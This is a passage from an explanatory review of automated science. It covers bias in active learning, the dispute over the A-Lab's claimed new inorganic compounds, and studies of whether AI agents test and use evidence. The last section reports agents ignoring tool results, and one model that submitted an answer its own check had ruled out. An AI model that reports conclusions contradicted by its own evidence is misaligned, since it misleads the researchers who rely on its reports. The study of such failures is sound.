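Assuming more noise is a weaker remedy than it first appears. Sloman and colleagues scored predictions by the probability each model gave to new data, which penalizes confident mistakes. Assuming ten times the noise cuts the penalty for a given miss to a hundredth. In the x² example, the loop would still test the two ends and fit roughly the same flat line. Someone who uses the model's stated uncertainty would be better protected, but the line would be just as wrong. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that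 assuming more noise also weakens the conclusions one can draw from limited data.

A second simulation was closer to real research. The learner offered a simulated person 200 possible gambles to accept or refuse, each with a chance of winning one amount and losing another. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. When the simulated person followed that theory, the learner learned faster from planned questions than from random ones, with no lasting bias. When the person followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real people better, planned questions led to worse predictions than random ones. Bias again tended to be greater when the mismatch was larger, though less consistently, and it again helped if the learner assumed noisier choices. Researchers use such models to estimate traits like impulsivity, so the bias could affect treatment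 advice as well as predictions.

### When the bias matters little, or even helps

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, tested reweighting the data as a direct correction for the bias that comes from letting an algorithm choose it. The less likely the algorithm was to choose a data point, the more that point counts in the fit. For simple linear regression, this brought the fitted line close to the one the full data would have given.

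Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to classify images, and found that correcting the bias from active learning left the results about the same or slightly worse. They attribute this to two errors that had partly cancelled out. A flexible network fits its training data too closely, which makes its average error on those data look too small. Active learning picks unusual, difficult examples, which makes the average error look too large. The correction removes only the second error, leaving the first uncorrected.

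So the bias should worry a team most when the model is too simple to follow the data. Scientists often want such models because their parameters are interpretable. A flexible network is safer because the two errors can cancel, but this requires them to be similar in size, which nobody arranges in advance. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights more generally for *evaluating* a finished model, where they add little work and usually help.

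Reweighting also requires every possible experiment to have some chance of being selected. In the x² example, the loop never tests the middle, and no weighting of readings from the ends can supply the missing information. The simplest fix is to choose at random some of the time. Suppose there are 21 evenly spaced test points, and the loop picks one of the ends 90% of the time and any of the 21 points the other 10%. Then each reading from the middle must count about 95 times as much as one from an end. In the long run the fit will approach the best straight line, but until then a single noisy reading can throw it off. Even in the long run, the fit is still a straight line and doesn't reveal that the true relationship is curved.

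### Planning rules that allow for a wrong model

Several recent papers try to build caution into the planning of experiments. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats planning as a game against an opponent who may distort the model by a limited amount. The solution reduces the influence of each reading by raising its probability under the model to a power α between 0 and 1. In a simulated regression where the line was right but extreme readings were more common than the model assumed, the typical error with optimal designs fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. In a simulated comparison of two treatments, it fell from 0.106 to 0.071. The team has to choose α before seeing any data, and a low value can make the designs so cautious that the loop learns little from the experiments.

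Barlas and colleagues also limit the influence of suspicious readings when choosing experiments and when interpreting the results. Their method tended to outperform the standard one when the data contained outliers, and sometimes when the model had the wrong kind of noise. In a simulated drug study, the method learned more slowly than the standard one when the model was right.

Neither paper tested a model that assumes the wrong shape of curve, and the x² example suggests that their methods could struggle with one. For a straight line, the score that Abdulsamad and colleagues propose is ½ log(1 + αv(x)/σ²), which is still highest at the ends of the range. A rule that plays down outliers might even make things worse, because a 0 that follows 100 readings near 1 looks like an equipment fault even though it is the most important reading in the campaign.

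Tang and colleagues tested a model with the wrong shape by fitting a straight line to a gently curved relation, with ten experiments per run. Their rule for choosing experiments multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. One favours experiments that make the tested conditions resemble those in which people will use the model. The other favours experiments where the current model's predictions differ from those of a second model, which the software trains to match the data while differing from the first. Fits to the experiments chosen by this rule predicted better than fits to experiments chosen at random or by expected information gain alone. The rule also did best in simulations of signal detection and drug dosing.

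The rule requires a description of the conditions in which people will use the model, which a team studying something new may not have, and its interacting settings need tuning. It also did much worse than the other methods when Barlas and colleagues tried it on a drug-dosing problem with outliers or noise that didn't match the model. Rivalry is unlikely to explain this result, since Sloman and Kaski worked on both papers. More likely, a rule that works for one kind of wrong model can fail with another. All three papers rely on simulations, so they can't show how often active learning bias misleads a working laboratory.

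### Setting aside some experiments at random

Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory trials to a planned series. For example, a team might let the loop plan 90% of its experiments and choose the other 10% at random from the whole permitted range.

In the x² example, the flat line is off by more than 0.3 over 84% of the interval. If each experiment has a 10% chance of being chosen at random, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first 20 is random and lands in that region. Narrow faults are much harder to find. If the model is wrong over only 2% of the range, the chance that a random experiment lands there is 18% even after 100 experiments. In both cases, about a tenth of the experiments are ones that the model rates as uninformative.

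Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021), in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, make a more radical case for choosing experiments at random. They simulated groups of scientists who collected observations, built theories from them and shared what they found. Each theory was a small neural network that compressed the observations and reconstructed them. Some groups looked for observations like those their theory already explained well (confirmation), and some for ones like those it explained badly (falsification). Other groups either tested where two members' theories disagreed, looked for novel observations or chose at random. This table gives each strategy's average error compared with random choice across 9,060 simulations, with negative numbers meaning less error.

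| Strategy | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Groups that used their theories to choose experiments explained their own data better than groups that chose at random, but they explained the whole domain worse. Judging by their own data, they would have thought they were doing well. Even groups that tried to falsify their theories had this problem, perhaps because they searched close to failures they already knew about.

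The result needs some caution because the final score favors representative data, which random choice tends to provide, while a real laboratory may care about a few important conditions. Even so, making 10% of experiments random may not be enough. All the non-random groups started with ten random observations and chose at random 10% of the time afterwards, and they still did poorly. They mixed these observations in with the rest of their data, much as the loop in the x² example might average away its reading at zero. A random experiment is more useful as a check, with the prediction recorded beforehand and a rule for how large an error should stop the loop.

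### Making rival models disagree

Comparing a model with a good rival can reveal where it fails faster than choosing experiments at random. In the x² example, every curve of the form y = 1 + c(x² − 1) passes through both of the loop's data points. These curves differ most from the flat line at x = 0, so a loop that chose the point of largest disagreement would test there. A rival can help even if it is wrong. A cubic without a squared term would lead the loop to test at about x = 0.58 or −0.58, where the flat line predicts 1 but the true value is 0.33.

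In AutoCog, Jagadish and colleagues' automated psychologist, each of the two theories has an agent that proposes experiments that should favor that theory. Before recruiting participants, the system simulates each proposed experiment with many parameter values from each theory's permitted range to check that the theories' predictions differ. These simulations cost little compared with paying participants for an experiment that couldn't have distinguished the theories.

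It is harder to explain why the disagreement strategy did so badly for Dubova and colleagues. One possible reason is that all their simulated scientists built the same type of small network, so they could disagree about details while sharing the same limits. Two straight lines with different slopes always differ most at one end of the range, so testing where they differ most will never reveal a curve. A useful rival model needs a different structure, and something has to generate it. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system that does this in an inner loop, where agents criticise and revise the current model between experiments. The system studies which sequences of coin flips look random to people. Before moving on to human participants, it reliably recovered models that the researchers had planted in simulations.

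After choosing the better of two theories, the loop also needs to check how far that theory's predictions are from the data, since both theories may be poor.

### Checking conditions that the loop never chose

The most direct check is to pick a few conditions before the campaign starts, measure them and keep the results away from the loop. In the x² example, five points at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 would give the flat line a mean squared error of 0.534, almost exactly the true 8/15. These points include x = 0, where the line is most wrong, and would give the team more information about the line's error than any number of readings at the ends.

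The held-out data need to cover the range over which the team intends to make claims, including conditions where the model predicts nothing of interest. A common shortcut is to hold back a random fifth of the data that the loop collected. In this example, all of those readings would come from the two ends, and the flat line would pass with no error beyond noise.

Testing the model on held-out experiments requires a few experiments whose results aren't used to train the model. Once someone uses a held-out result to repair the model, that result becomes ordinary training data, and the next version needs to be tested under new conditions.

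## Checking how the loop reads its measurements: the A-Lab case

A held-out experiment is useful only if the loop reads the result correctly. The best-documented dispute over such readings concerns the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. An outside team reviewed the results for each compound and concluded that none was new.

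### How the A-Lab decides that it has succeeded

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. Target: the researchers choose compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. Each must be stable, or nearly so, according to the calculations, and absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of crystals that people have made.
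2. Recipe: a model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model sets the temperature.
3. Synthesis: robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
4. Measurement: an instrument takes an eight-minute X-ray scan.
5. Interpretation: a neural network names the crystals in the powder, and a second program fits the scan and estimates how much of each crystal is present.
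6. Decision: if the target makes up more than half of the powder, the lab stops. Otherwise an active-learning algorithm proposes another recipe, until it runs out of recipes.

The lab tried 353 recipes, and by its own readings about 30% produced their target. The feedback sometimes helped a lot. Early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ stopped at two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm then tried ingredients not yet known to form either compound. The reaction went through a different intermediate, and the yield reached 75%.

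Step 5 determines both what the lab does next and what it counts as a success, so an error there affects everything else.

### X-ray diffraction and Rietveld fitting

A crystal contains layers of atoms at regular distances. When X-rays hit it, the waves reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A scan of a powder is a graph with a peak at each of these angles, which chemists label by 2θ. The peaks' positions depend on the distances in the crystal. Their heights depend partly on which elements are where in the crystal, because X-rays scatter from electrons and heavier atoms have more of them. If the powder contains several kinds of crystal, their peaks appear on the same graph and often overlap.

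To interpret a scan, chemists use Rietveld fitting. They start from a proposed crystal structure, calculate the scan it should give, and adjust details such as the distances and peak widths until the two match as closely as possible. A common measure of the remaining misfit is:

Rwp = √[ Σ w (observed − calculated)² / Σ w observed² ]

The sums run over all the measured angles, and w gives more weight to more precise readings. A low value means that the proposed structure can reproduce the scan, but other structures may also be able to.

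The A-Lab's fitting program learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering Rwp. According to the supplement to their paper, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight scans, all of samples of a single compound, and evaluated it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was a narrow range of samples for a lab with 58 targets containing 33 elements.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, object to relying on any such score alone. A missing peak can mean that the whole structure is wrong, yet it may raise the misfit no more than slightly wrong peak shapes, which are usually a minor flaw.

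### Disorder in predicted crystals

In many crystals, the atoms' positions form a regular pattern but the elements occupying them do not. For example, sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium share one set of positions at random. Chemists call this compositional disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element occupies its own set of positions.

The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the standard calculations can't represent a position that is half one element and half another. This makes the A-Lab's choice of targets risky. Suppose chemists made a compound in 1986 and the ICSD lists it as disordered. The Materials Project may have an ordered version with the same composition, marked as theoretical because the ICSD has no matching entry. A search for stable compounds that nobody has made will then pick out ordered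 versions of materials that people made decades ago.

The furnace may then produce the disordered version. When two elements share a set of positions equally, mixing them randomly lowers the crystal's free energy, which favours disorder. The reduction is up to kT ln 2 per atom on those positions, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 76 millielectronvolts (meV) at 1,000 °C. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, one of the A-Lab's targets, 4 of the 21 atoms can mix this way, so the reduction averages about 14 meV per atom. The researchers accepted targets calculated to be within 10 meV per atom of stability. Those calculations apply at absolute zero, where mixing doesn't lower the free energy, so they left out an effect that can be larger than this margin.

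### The critique

The 2023 paper counted 41 successes by the lab itself and two more that staff obtained by reprocessing samples by hand. Leeman and colleagues examined all 43. In seven, the target made up less than half of the powder, which left 36 full successes. In 35 of the 36, they found at least one of four errors:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor and often misses strong peaks | 18 |
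| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| The target is an ordered version of a known disordered material, with no evidence of order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature as predicted | 3 |

The third row is the source of Leeman and colleagues' estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. The second row covers related cases, in which an ordered structure fitted badly and the A-Lab team suspected disorder, so they fitted a disordered version and still counted the result as a success. Leeman and colleagues describe this as changing the prediction to match the data.

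Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound whose yield active learning had raised, had none of the four errors. Other researchers described it as a natural mineral in 2023. Leeman and colleagues accept that the lab made it and are willing to accept two other syntheses, though they think the fits for those are poor. That gives 3 correct syntheses out of 58 targets, and all three compounds are known.

They didn't have the raw scans, so they reconstructed them from published graphs, and they don't present their alternative fits as definitive. These limits matter more for fine comparisons of peak heights than for predicted peaks that are plainly absent.

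They also accuse the A-Lab team of using only positive tests, that is, of looking for evidence that the target had formed without checking whether known materials could explain the same scan. This is slightly too broad, because the neural network did choose between the target and known crystals containing the same elements. But Szymanski and colleagues gave the lab no earlier experimental reports of the targets themselves. Withholding these reports was a reasonable way to test whether the lab could devise recipes, but it seems to have also removed the known material most easily mistaken for each target when reading the scans.

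### One compound worked through

The A-Lab's target Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead, has the same composition as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, which chemists reported in 1986. Doubling every number in the older formula gives Pb₄Sn₂Sb₂O₁₃. In the older material, tin and antimony are arranged randomly over the same positions, while in the A-Lab's target they alternate in a fixed pattern.

The known material and the target should differ in their peak positions, which depend on the size of the repeating unit. Leeman and colleagues give 10.565 ångströms (Å) for the known material and, converted to the same shape, 10.617 Å for the target. For X-rays from a copper source, this 0.5% difference would move the main peak from 29.26° to 29.11°. An instrument can measure that shift, but the fitting program was allowed to stretch or shrink the repeating unit by up to 10%, so it could adjust either structure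 to fit the scan.

The peak heights are no more helpful. A neutral tin atom has 50 electrons and a neutral antimony atom has 51, but in this compound tin has lost four and antimony five, leaving both with 46. Swapping the two elements therefore barely changes the X-ray pattern. The ordered arrangement should add a few extra peaks, but Leeman and colleagues calculated that these would be very faint, and the two complete patterns look almost identical.

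They then fitted the A-Lab's scan with the known material plus some tin oxide, and the fit was good. The chemists who made the material in 1986 had also found a little tin oxide in their sample.

This scan is like the experiment in the previous section, where both explanations predicted the same result. If a chemist already thought the disordered version was nine times as likely as the ordered one, a perfect fit to the scan should leave the odds at nine to one, and repeating the scan would hardly change them.

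For some other targets, the ordered and disordered versions should give visibly different scans:

| Target | Expected sign of order | What the A-Lab's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ | A very strong peak at 17.9° | No such strong peak |
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Extra peaks, including one near 21.1° | No extra peaks |
| Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ | A peak at 18.4° that is 59% as high as the tallest, instead of 33% | A peak much lower than the ordered model predicted |
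| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | An extra peak at 9.3° | Nothing, because the scan started at 10° |

The Mg₃NiO₄ sample, which staff obtained by regrinding and reheating, has a simple alternative explanation. Chemists have known for years that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide dissolve in each other in any proportion. As the share of nickel rises, the size of the repeating unit falls steadily from 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's structure file gives 4.203 Å, so the share of nickel should be about (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26, or one metal atom in four. The ingredients were mixed in the same proportion, so the two oxides had apparently just dissolved in each other.

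### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, responded on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he supplied more data to support the syntheses and agreed that a person could fit the scans better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous lab could do.

*Nature* published a formal correction in January 2026, a date given by Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In this *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the scans by hand and upheld 36 of 40 successes. They classed the other four as inconclusive, because X-ray diffraction alone couldn't separate the target from other known materials. They removed a forty-first compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis. (These 36 are not the same set as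 the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' table, which excluded the seven low-yield products and included the two made with human help.)

Dairaghi puts the lab's misattribution rate at 12%. Four out of 40 is 10%, so the 12% probably includes the removed compound, which makes it five out of 41.

In the correction, the team also restates its claim of novelty, saying it meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. But the copy of the corrected paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has "41 novel compounds" in its one-sentence summary.

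A table in the corrected supplement gives a better idea of how much was new. It lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 remaining targets. Counting the four inconclusive cases and the two syntheses that needed human help, the results divide like this:

| | Made, or possibly made | Not made |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report found | 38 | 6 |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 |

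The A-Lab thus succeeded with up to 86% of the targets that had a known relative, but at most 31% of those without one. Compounds are, as expected, easier to make if someone has made them before, and only 13 targets had no known relative. Still, the overall success rate is a poor guide to how well the lab would do with truly new materials. Leeman and colleagues also dispute all four successes in the bottom row. They consider three of the fits too poor to count as evidence, and point out that the fourth target, CaNi(PO₃)₄, should give almost the same scan as a known compound without calcium.

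The team had tried to screen out known compounds by checking two collections of published ones. This failed, possibly because the formula is written differently in many of the earlier reports, for example with half as many atoms or as one point in a continuous range of mixtures.

### What is still in dispute

Neither side now claims that the A-Lab discovered 41 materials new to science, but they still disagree about whether a disordered product counts as the target. Szymanski and colleagues count it if it has the same overall composition and basic crystal structure as the target, arguing that the database can only represent compounds as ordered. Leeman and colleagues do not count it, because order affects magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, and because the disordered version is often the material that was already known.

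They also disagree about what the scans prove. Szymanski and colleagues say that for each of their 36 successes, the fit is satisfactory only if the target is included, while Leeman and colleagues say the data can support the opposite conclusion in at least 40 of the 43 cases. The Leeman paper came out almost two years before the correction, so it doesn't respond to the new analysis.

Part of this second disagreement comes from the first. A good fit with the 1986 lead compound counts as a success only if "the target" includes its disordered version, which the two sides dispute. But that can't explain every case. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, Leeman and colleagues fitted the scan with a mixture of leftover ingredients and two known compounds, which made up 44% and 21% of the powder. Only the 21% component has the target's composition, so if they are right, the target fell short of the 50% mark even if its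 disordered version counts.

The success rate depends heavily on the rule:

| What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
| The lab's software detects the target, as reported in 2023 | 41 of 58 (71%) |
| Manual analysis confirms the target or a partly disordered version | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| The predicted compound forms, even if it is already known | 3 of 58 (5%), by Leeman and colleagues' count |
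| The predicted compound forms and is new to science | 0 of 58, by the same count |

The second row shows whether the robots can make a powder of roughly the intended kind, and 63% is a respectable result. The last row is the right test for a claim of discovery, and there Leeman and colleagues have the better case. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) adopts this stricter rule for its own tests. It also shows that the rule can be met, since another group attempted 16 compounds that calculations had rated as stable, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure, at compositions not found in the experimental literature.

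### Why the loop could not find these errors

The A-Lab relied on the same database, the Materials Project, to propose its target and to test the result. It chose the target from the database and used the target's calculated structure to predict the scan. Since the database contains no disordered structures, neither the choice of target nor the predicted scan allowed for the most likely alternative, that the product was disordered.

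The lab tried another recipe when it found too little of a target and stopped when it found enough. A later attempt could therefore correct a false failure, but a false success ended the search. The lab tried about six recipes per target on average. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5% chance of a false success, six attempts would give a 26% chance of at least one. For a disordered material that looks just like the target, the chance of a false success could be close to 100% on the first attempt.

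Some disputed readings also entered the list of observed reactions that the A-Lab uses to predict which recipes are worth trying. The 88 entries include one reaction recorded as producing KMn₃O₆ and another as producing Ba₂ZrSnO₆. Leeman and colleagues think the first product was more likely one or more known layered compounds, and that the second was the mixture described above. If they are right, these errors could affect the lab's later choice of recipes.

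More experiments chosen at random, as the previous section discussed, wouldn't have solved this, because the same software would have read the results.

### Checks that would have caught them

The easiest check can be done before the scan. For each target, software can calculate the patterns of the predicted structure, its disordered versions and any known materials that the ingredients might form, and then find where the patterns differ. This would have shown that the scan for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ needed to start below 10°. It would also have shown that an ordinary scan couldn't determine whether the lab had made the predicted tin and antimony compound, so the lab could have recorded that result as undecided instead of as a success.

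Another check is to fit the known alternatives to the scan and accept the new material only if it fits better. Members of the A-Lab team have since built software that does much of this, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). The program starts with a list of known crystals containing the right elements. It tries them alone and in combinations of up to five, adding crystals as long as the fit improves enough. It reports all the combinations that fit about equally well, so that a person can choose between them or another instrument can be used to tell them apart.

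They compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program, on mixtures of known ingredients and on the products of reactions in the A-Lab:

| Test, 20 samples each | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, 2-minute scans: all ingredients right | 18 | 16 | not tested |
| Known mixtures, 8-minute scans: all ingredients right | 20 | 18 | not tested |
| Reaction products: every peak accounted for | 15 | 7 | 16 |

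The last row is weaker evidence than the first two. Nobody knew for certain what the reaction products contained, so the test was whether the proposed crystals accounted for every peak. The worked example above shows that the wrong crystal can also account for every peak. The expert had also seen Dara's suggestions. But the analysis usually took less time than the scan, so a loop could run it on every sample.

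Dara isn't designed to work out which element occupies which position. It groups crystals with nearly identical patterns, so it would probably put the 1986 lead compound and the A-Lab's target together. The team could tell from this that the scan was ambiguous, but not which material was in the powder.

Leeman and colleagues also recommend measuring composition. That would help with CaNi(PO₃)₄, because the known compound that resembles it contains no calcium. The measurement would have to distinguish individual grains, since calcium was among the ingredients and an average over the whole powder would show it whichever compound had formed. Measuring composition can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one with the same formula, so it wouldn't resolve most of the 24 cases in the largest group of errors.

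Those cases need a technique that is sensitive to order. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, not electrons, so they can distinguish some neighbouring elements that scatter X-rays similarly. Leeman and colleagues mention earlier work that used neutrons to detect partial ordering of nickel with zinc and with cobalt, in compounds closely related to several of the A-Lab's targets. Single-crystal X-ray diffraction also gives more reliable structures than a powder scan, but it requires growing a crystal first.

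### The same mistake outside the A-Lab

Disorder has also caused trouble for researchers who didn't use a closed loop. Microsoft presented the compound TaCr₂O₆ as a demonstration of MatterGen, an AI model that proposes new crystals. Juelsholt's 2025 seminar abstract notes that the sample turned out to be disordered. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, notes that the MatterGen team had tried to allow for disorder by comparing ordered and disordered structures, so knowing about the problem doesn't always prevent it.

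This kind of disorder may be widespread among predicted crystals. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) finds that a substantial share of AI-generated structures that look new belong to families with a known disordered member. It also cites predictions that most of the structures in GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of calculated crystals, are prone to such disorder. Those predictions also come from models, so they justify checking each candidate but don't prove that most are wrong.

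The problem is less severe for chemicals made of separate molecules. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that changing the composition of a molecular compound usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. But in an inorganic solid, one element can replace another while the structure stays the same.

### Faults in the equipment

The A-Lab is much better at noticing mechanical faults. Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average fault rate of about 3.9% while running 2,455 samples over a year and a half. Mechanical faults, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, made up 89% of the total, and the rest were communication failures between devices. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples. When a fault occurs, the software pauses the affected task until a person steps in. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps.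 Can the science keep up?* describes a graduate student who gets an alert at night, looks through the lab's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

A misread scan is harder to detect than a dropped crucible, because the next step can go ahead after a misreading but not without the crucible. To catch a misreading, the lab needs something to compare it with, and the A-Lab team had such a comparison in two cases.

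The first was an error in the calculated structures. Szymanski and colleagues compared 11,519 of them with measurements of the same crystals and found that the calculated volumes were 4.32% too large on average. A systematic error of that size would move a peak near 30° by about 0.4°. The team trained a model to correct the volumes, and it reduced the typical error from 4.02% to 1.78% on structures it hadn't seen.

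The second was a loss of material in the furnace. Every attempt to make CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed, and the team suspected that a phosphate ingredient was evaporating. They measured the elements in one product with an electron microscope and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom. The recipe called for about 0.66, so over 40% of the phosphorus had been lost. The loop had kept trying new recipes despite this loss, and people had to use a second instrument to confirm the cause.

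Some autonomous laboratories include a second instrument from the start. A referee's report in the *Peer Review File* for *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* describes a system that uses both nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms in a molecule are connected, and mass spectrometry, which measures the molecule's mass. A wrong product could still pass both tests if it resembled the intended one in both respects.

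## Checking that an AI agent's conclusions follow its evidence

An AI agent can have accurate measurements and still draw a conclusion they don't support, because it may have favoured an answer before it looked at the data. To check for this, a team can test whether the agent looks for evidence against its hypothesis, uses the evidence it finds, and would change its answer if the data changed. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and an agent can have one without the others.

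### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play Wason's number game with various hidden rules. In each of 45 rounds, a model gave its best guess at the rule and then tested three new numbers, but it was never told whether the guess was right.

Every starting triple fitted at least four plausible rules. In −9, 55, −71, for example, all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of 3.

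The study tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each of the eleven resulting set-ups played 80 games. Without extra help, the share of games in which the model named the right rule at some point ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Jhaveri and colleagues used Wason's ratio to measure how players chose tests. As a share of all tests, triples that did not fit the player's current guess ranged from 12% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning to 42% for Qwen3-14B without it. Gemini's share was 40%. So in every set-up, most tests fitted the player's guess.

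They then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" asks the player to pick a feature of an earlier triple, make a new triple that is opposite in that respect, and see whether it still fits. "Dual goal" asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all the rest, called MED. The player then hears "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a triple that breaks the main rule becomes an example of the other one. Averaging the results for each set-up gives these success rates:

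| | No extra prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The improvement from 42% to 56% that Jhaveri and colleagues report matches the average of the two prompts in the top row. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, thinking in opposites raised the share of tests that violated the current guess from 12% to 35%, and the success rate from 41% to 61%. Across models and prompts, success rates were generally higher when models ran more such tests.

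That can't be the whole explanation, because the three Qwen models found more rules with reasoning than without it, even though a smaller share of their tests contradicted their guesses. Perhaps reasoning helped them make better guesses from the same answers. Some hidden rules were also narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and by Klayman and Ha's argument, a low share of disconfirming tests is not always a mistake for such rules.

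Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can make the habit more permanent. Jhaveri and colleagues collected tests that Qwen3 models had chosen under the opposites prompt, including tests from games they lost, and trained the same models to choose such tests without the prompt. On number rules outside the training set, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with the prompt. They also improved at a different game, in which the player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on, though adapting the prompt to that game helped more.

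The training also helped with difficult mathematics. When researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times, the trained 8B model solved 60% of one problem set, compared with 33% for the original model. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be due to chance. These mathematics results may be the least relevant to research, because an AI agent testing its own hypotheses usually has nobody to tell it that its answer is wrong.

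Answers in the number game are instant, free and always correct, so its success rates can't predict how often an agent would find a mechanism in a laboratory. The effect of the prompts is more useful, because it is easy to add a paragraph to a tester's instructions and see whether its choice of experiments changes.

### Using the evidence that comes back

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied what agents do with results. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form hypotheses, for example to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify the ions in a solution or reconstruct a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

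To analyse the reasoning, they turned the logs of some runs into diagrams:

1. Label the steps: a language model marks each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer. Everything that a tool returns counts as evidence.
2. Link them: the model draws arrows between related steps, such as from a result to the judgement it informed, and quotes the words that justify each arrow.
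3. Search for patterns: software looks for certain arrangements of steps and arrows. If no arrow leads from a result to a later step, the result counts as ignored evidence.

| Pattern | Share of logs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent never used | 68% |
| A hypothesis that it never tested | 53% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 71% |
| A revision prompted by contrary evidence | 26% |
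| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 possible structures for a molecule, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list. In another, it compared a simulated spectrum with the measured one and found six hydrogen atoms where there should have been three. It concluded "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

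The percentages are less certain than these examples because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, did the labelling, and it seems to have labelled only 626 of the 25,000 logs. It showed no sign of favouring itself, since it found ignored evidence in 81% of its own logs, 77% of GPT-4o's and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Missing arrows are a more serious concern. The labelling model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. It also read each log in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. Either problem would make it look as if the agent had ignored evidence it used. Three experts reviewed 25 logs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they appear to have checked only the existing labels and arrows, which would provide little information about missing arrows.

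The 68% figure also sounds worse than it is, because a single unused result seems to be enough to put a log in this category. If each result had a 5% chance of going unused, 64% of logs with 20 results would contain at least one. Some results can also reasonably be ignored, such as a list of the files in a folder. This may be why the rate was higher in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%).

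The 26% should be read with similar care, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Contradictions that the agent neither resolved nor answered with a new hypothesis are more informative. They appeared in 23% of Claude's logs, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for revision after contrary evidence. An appendix's text gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while the table beside it gives 41% and 21%. The overall 26% is consistent with the table.

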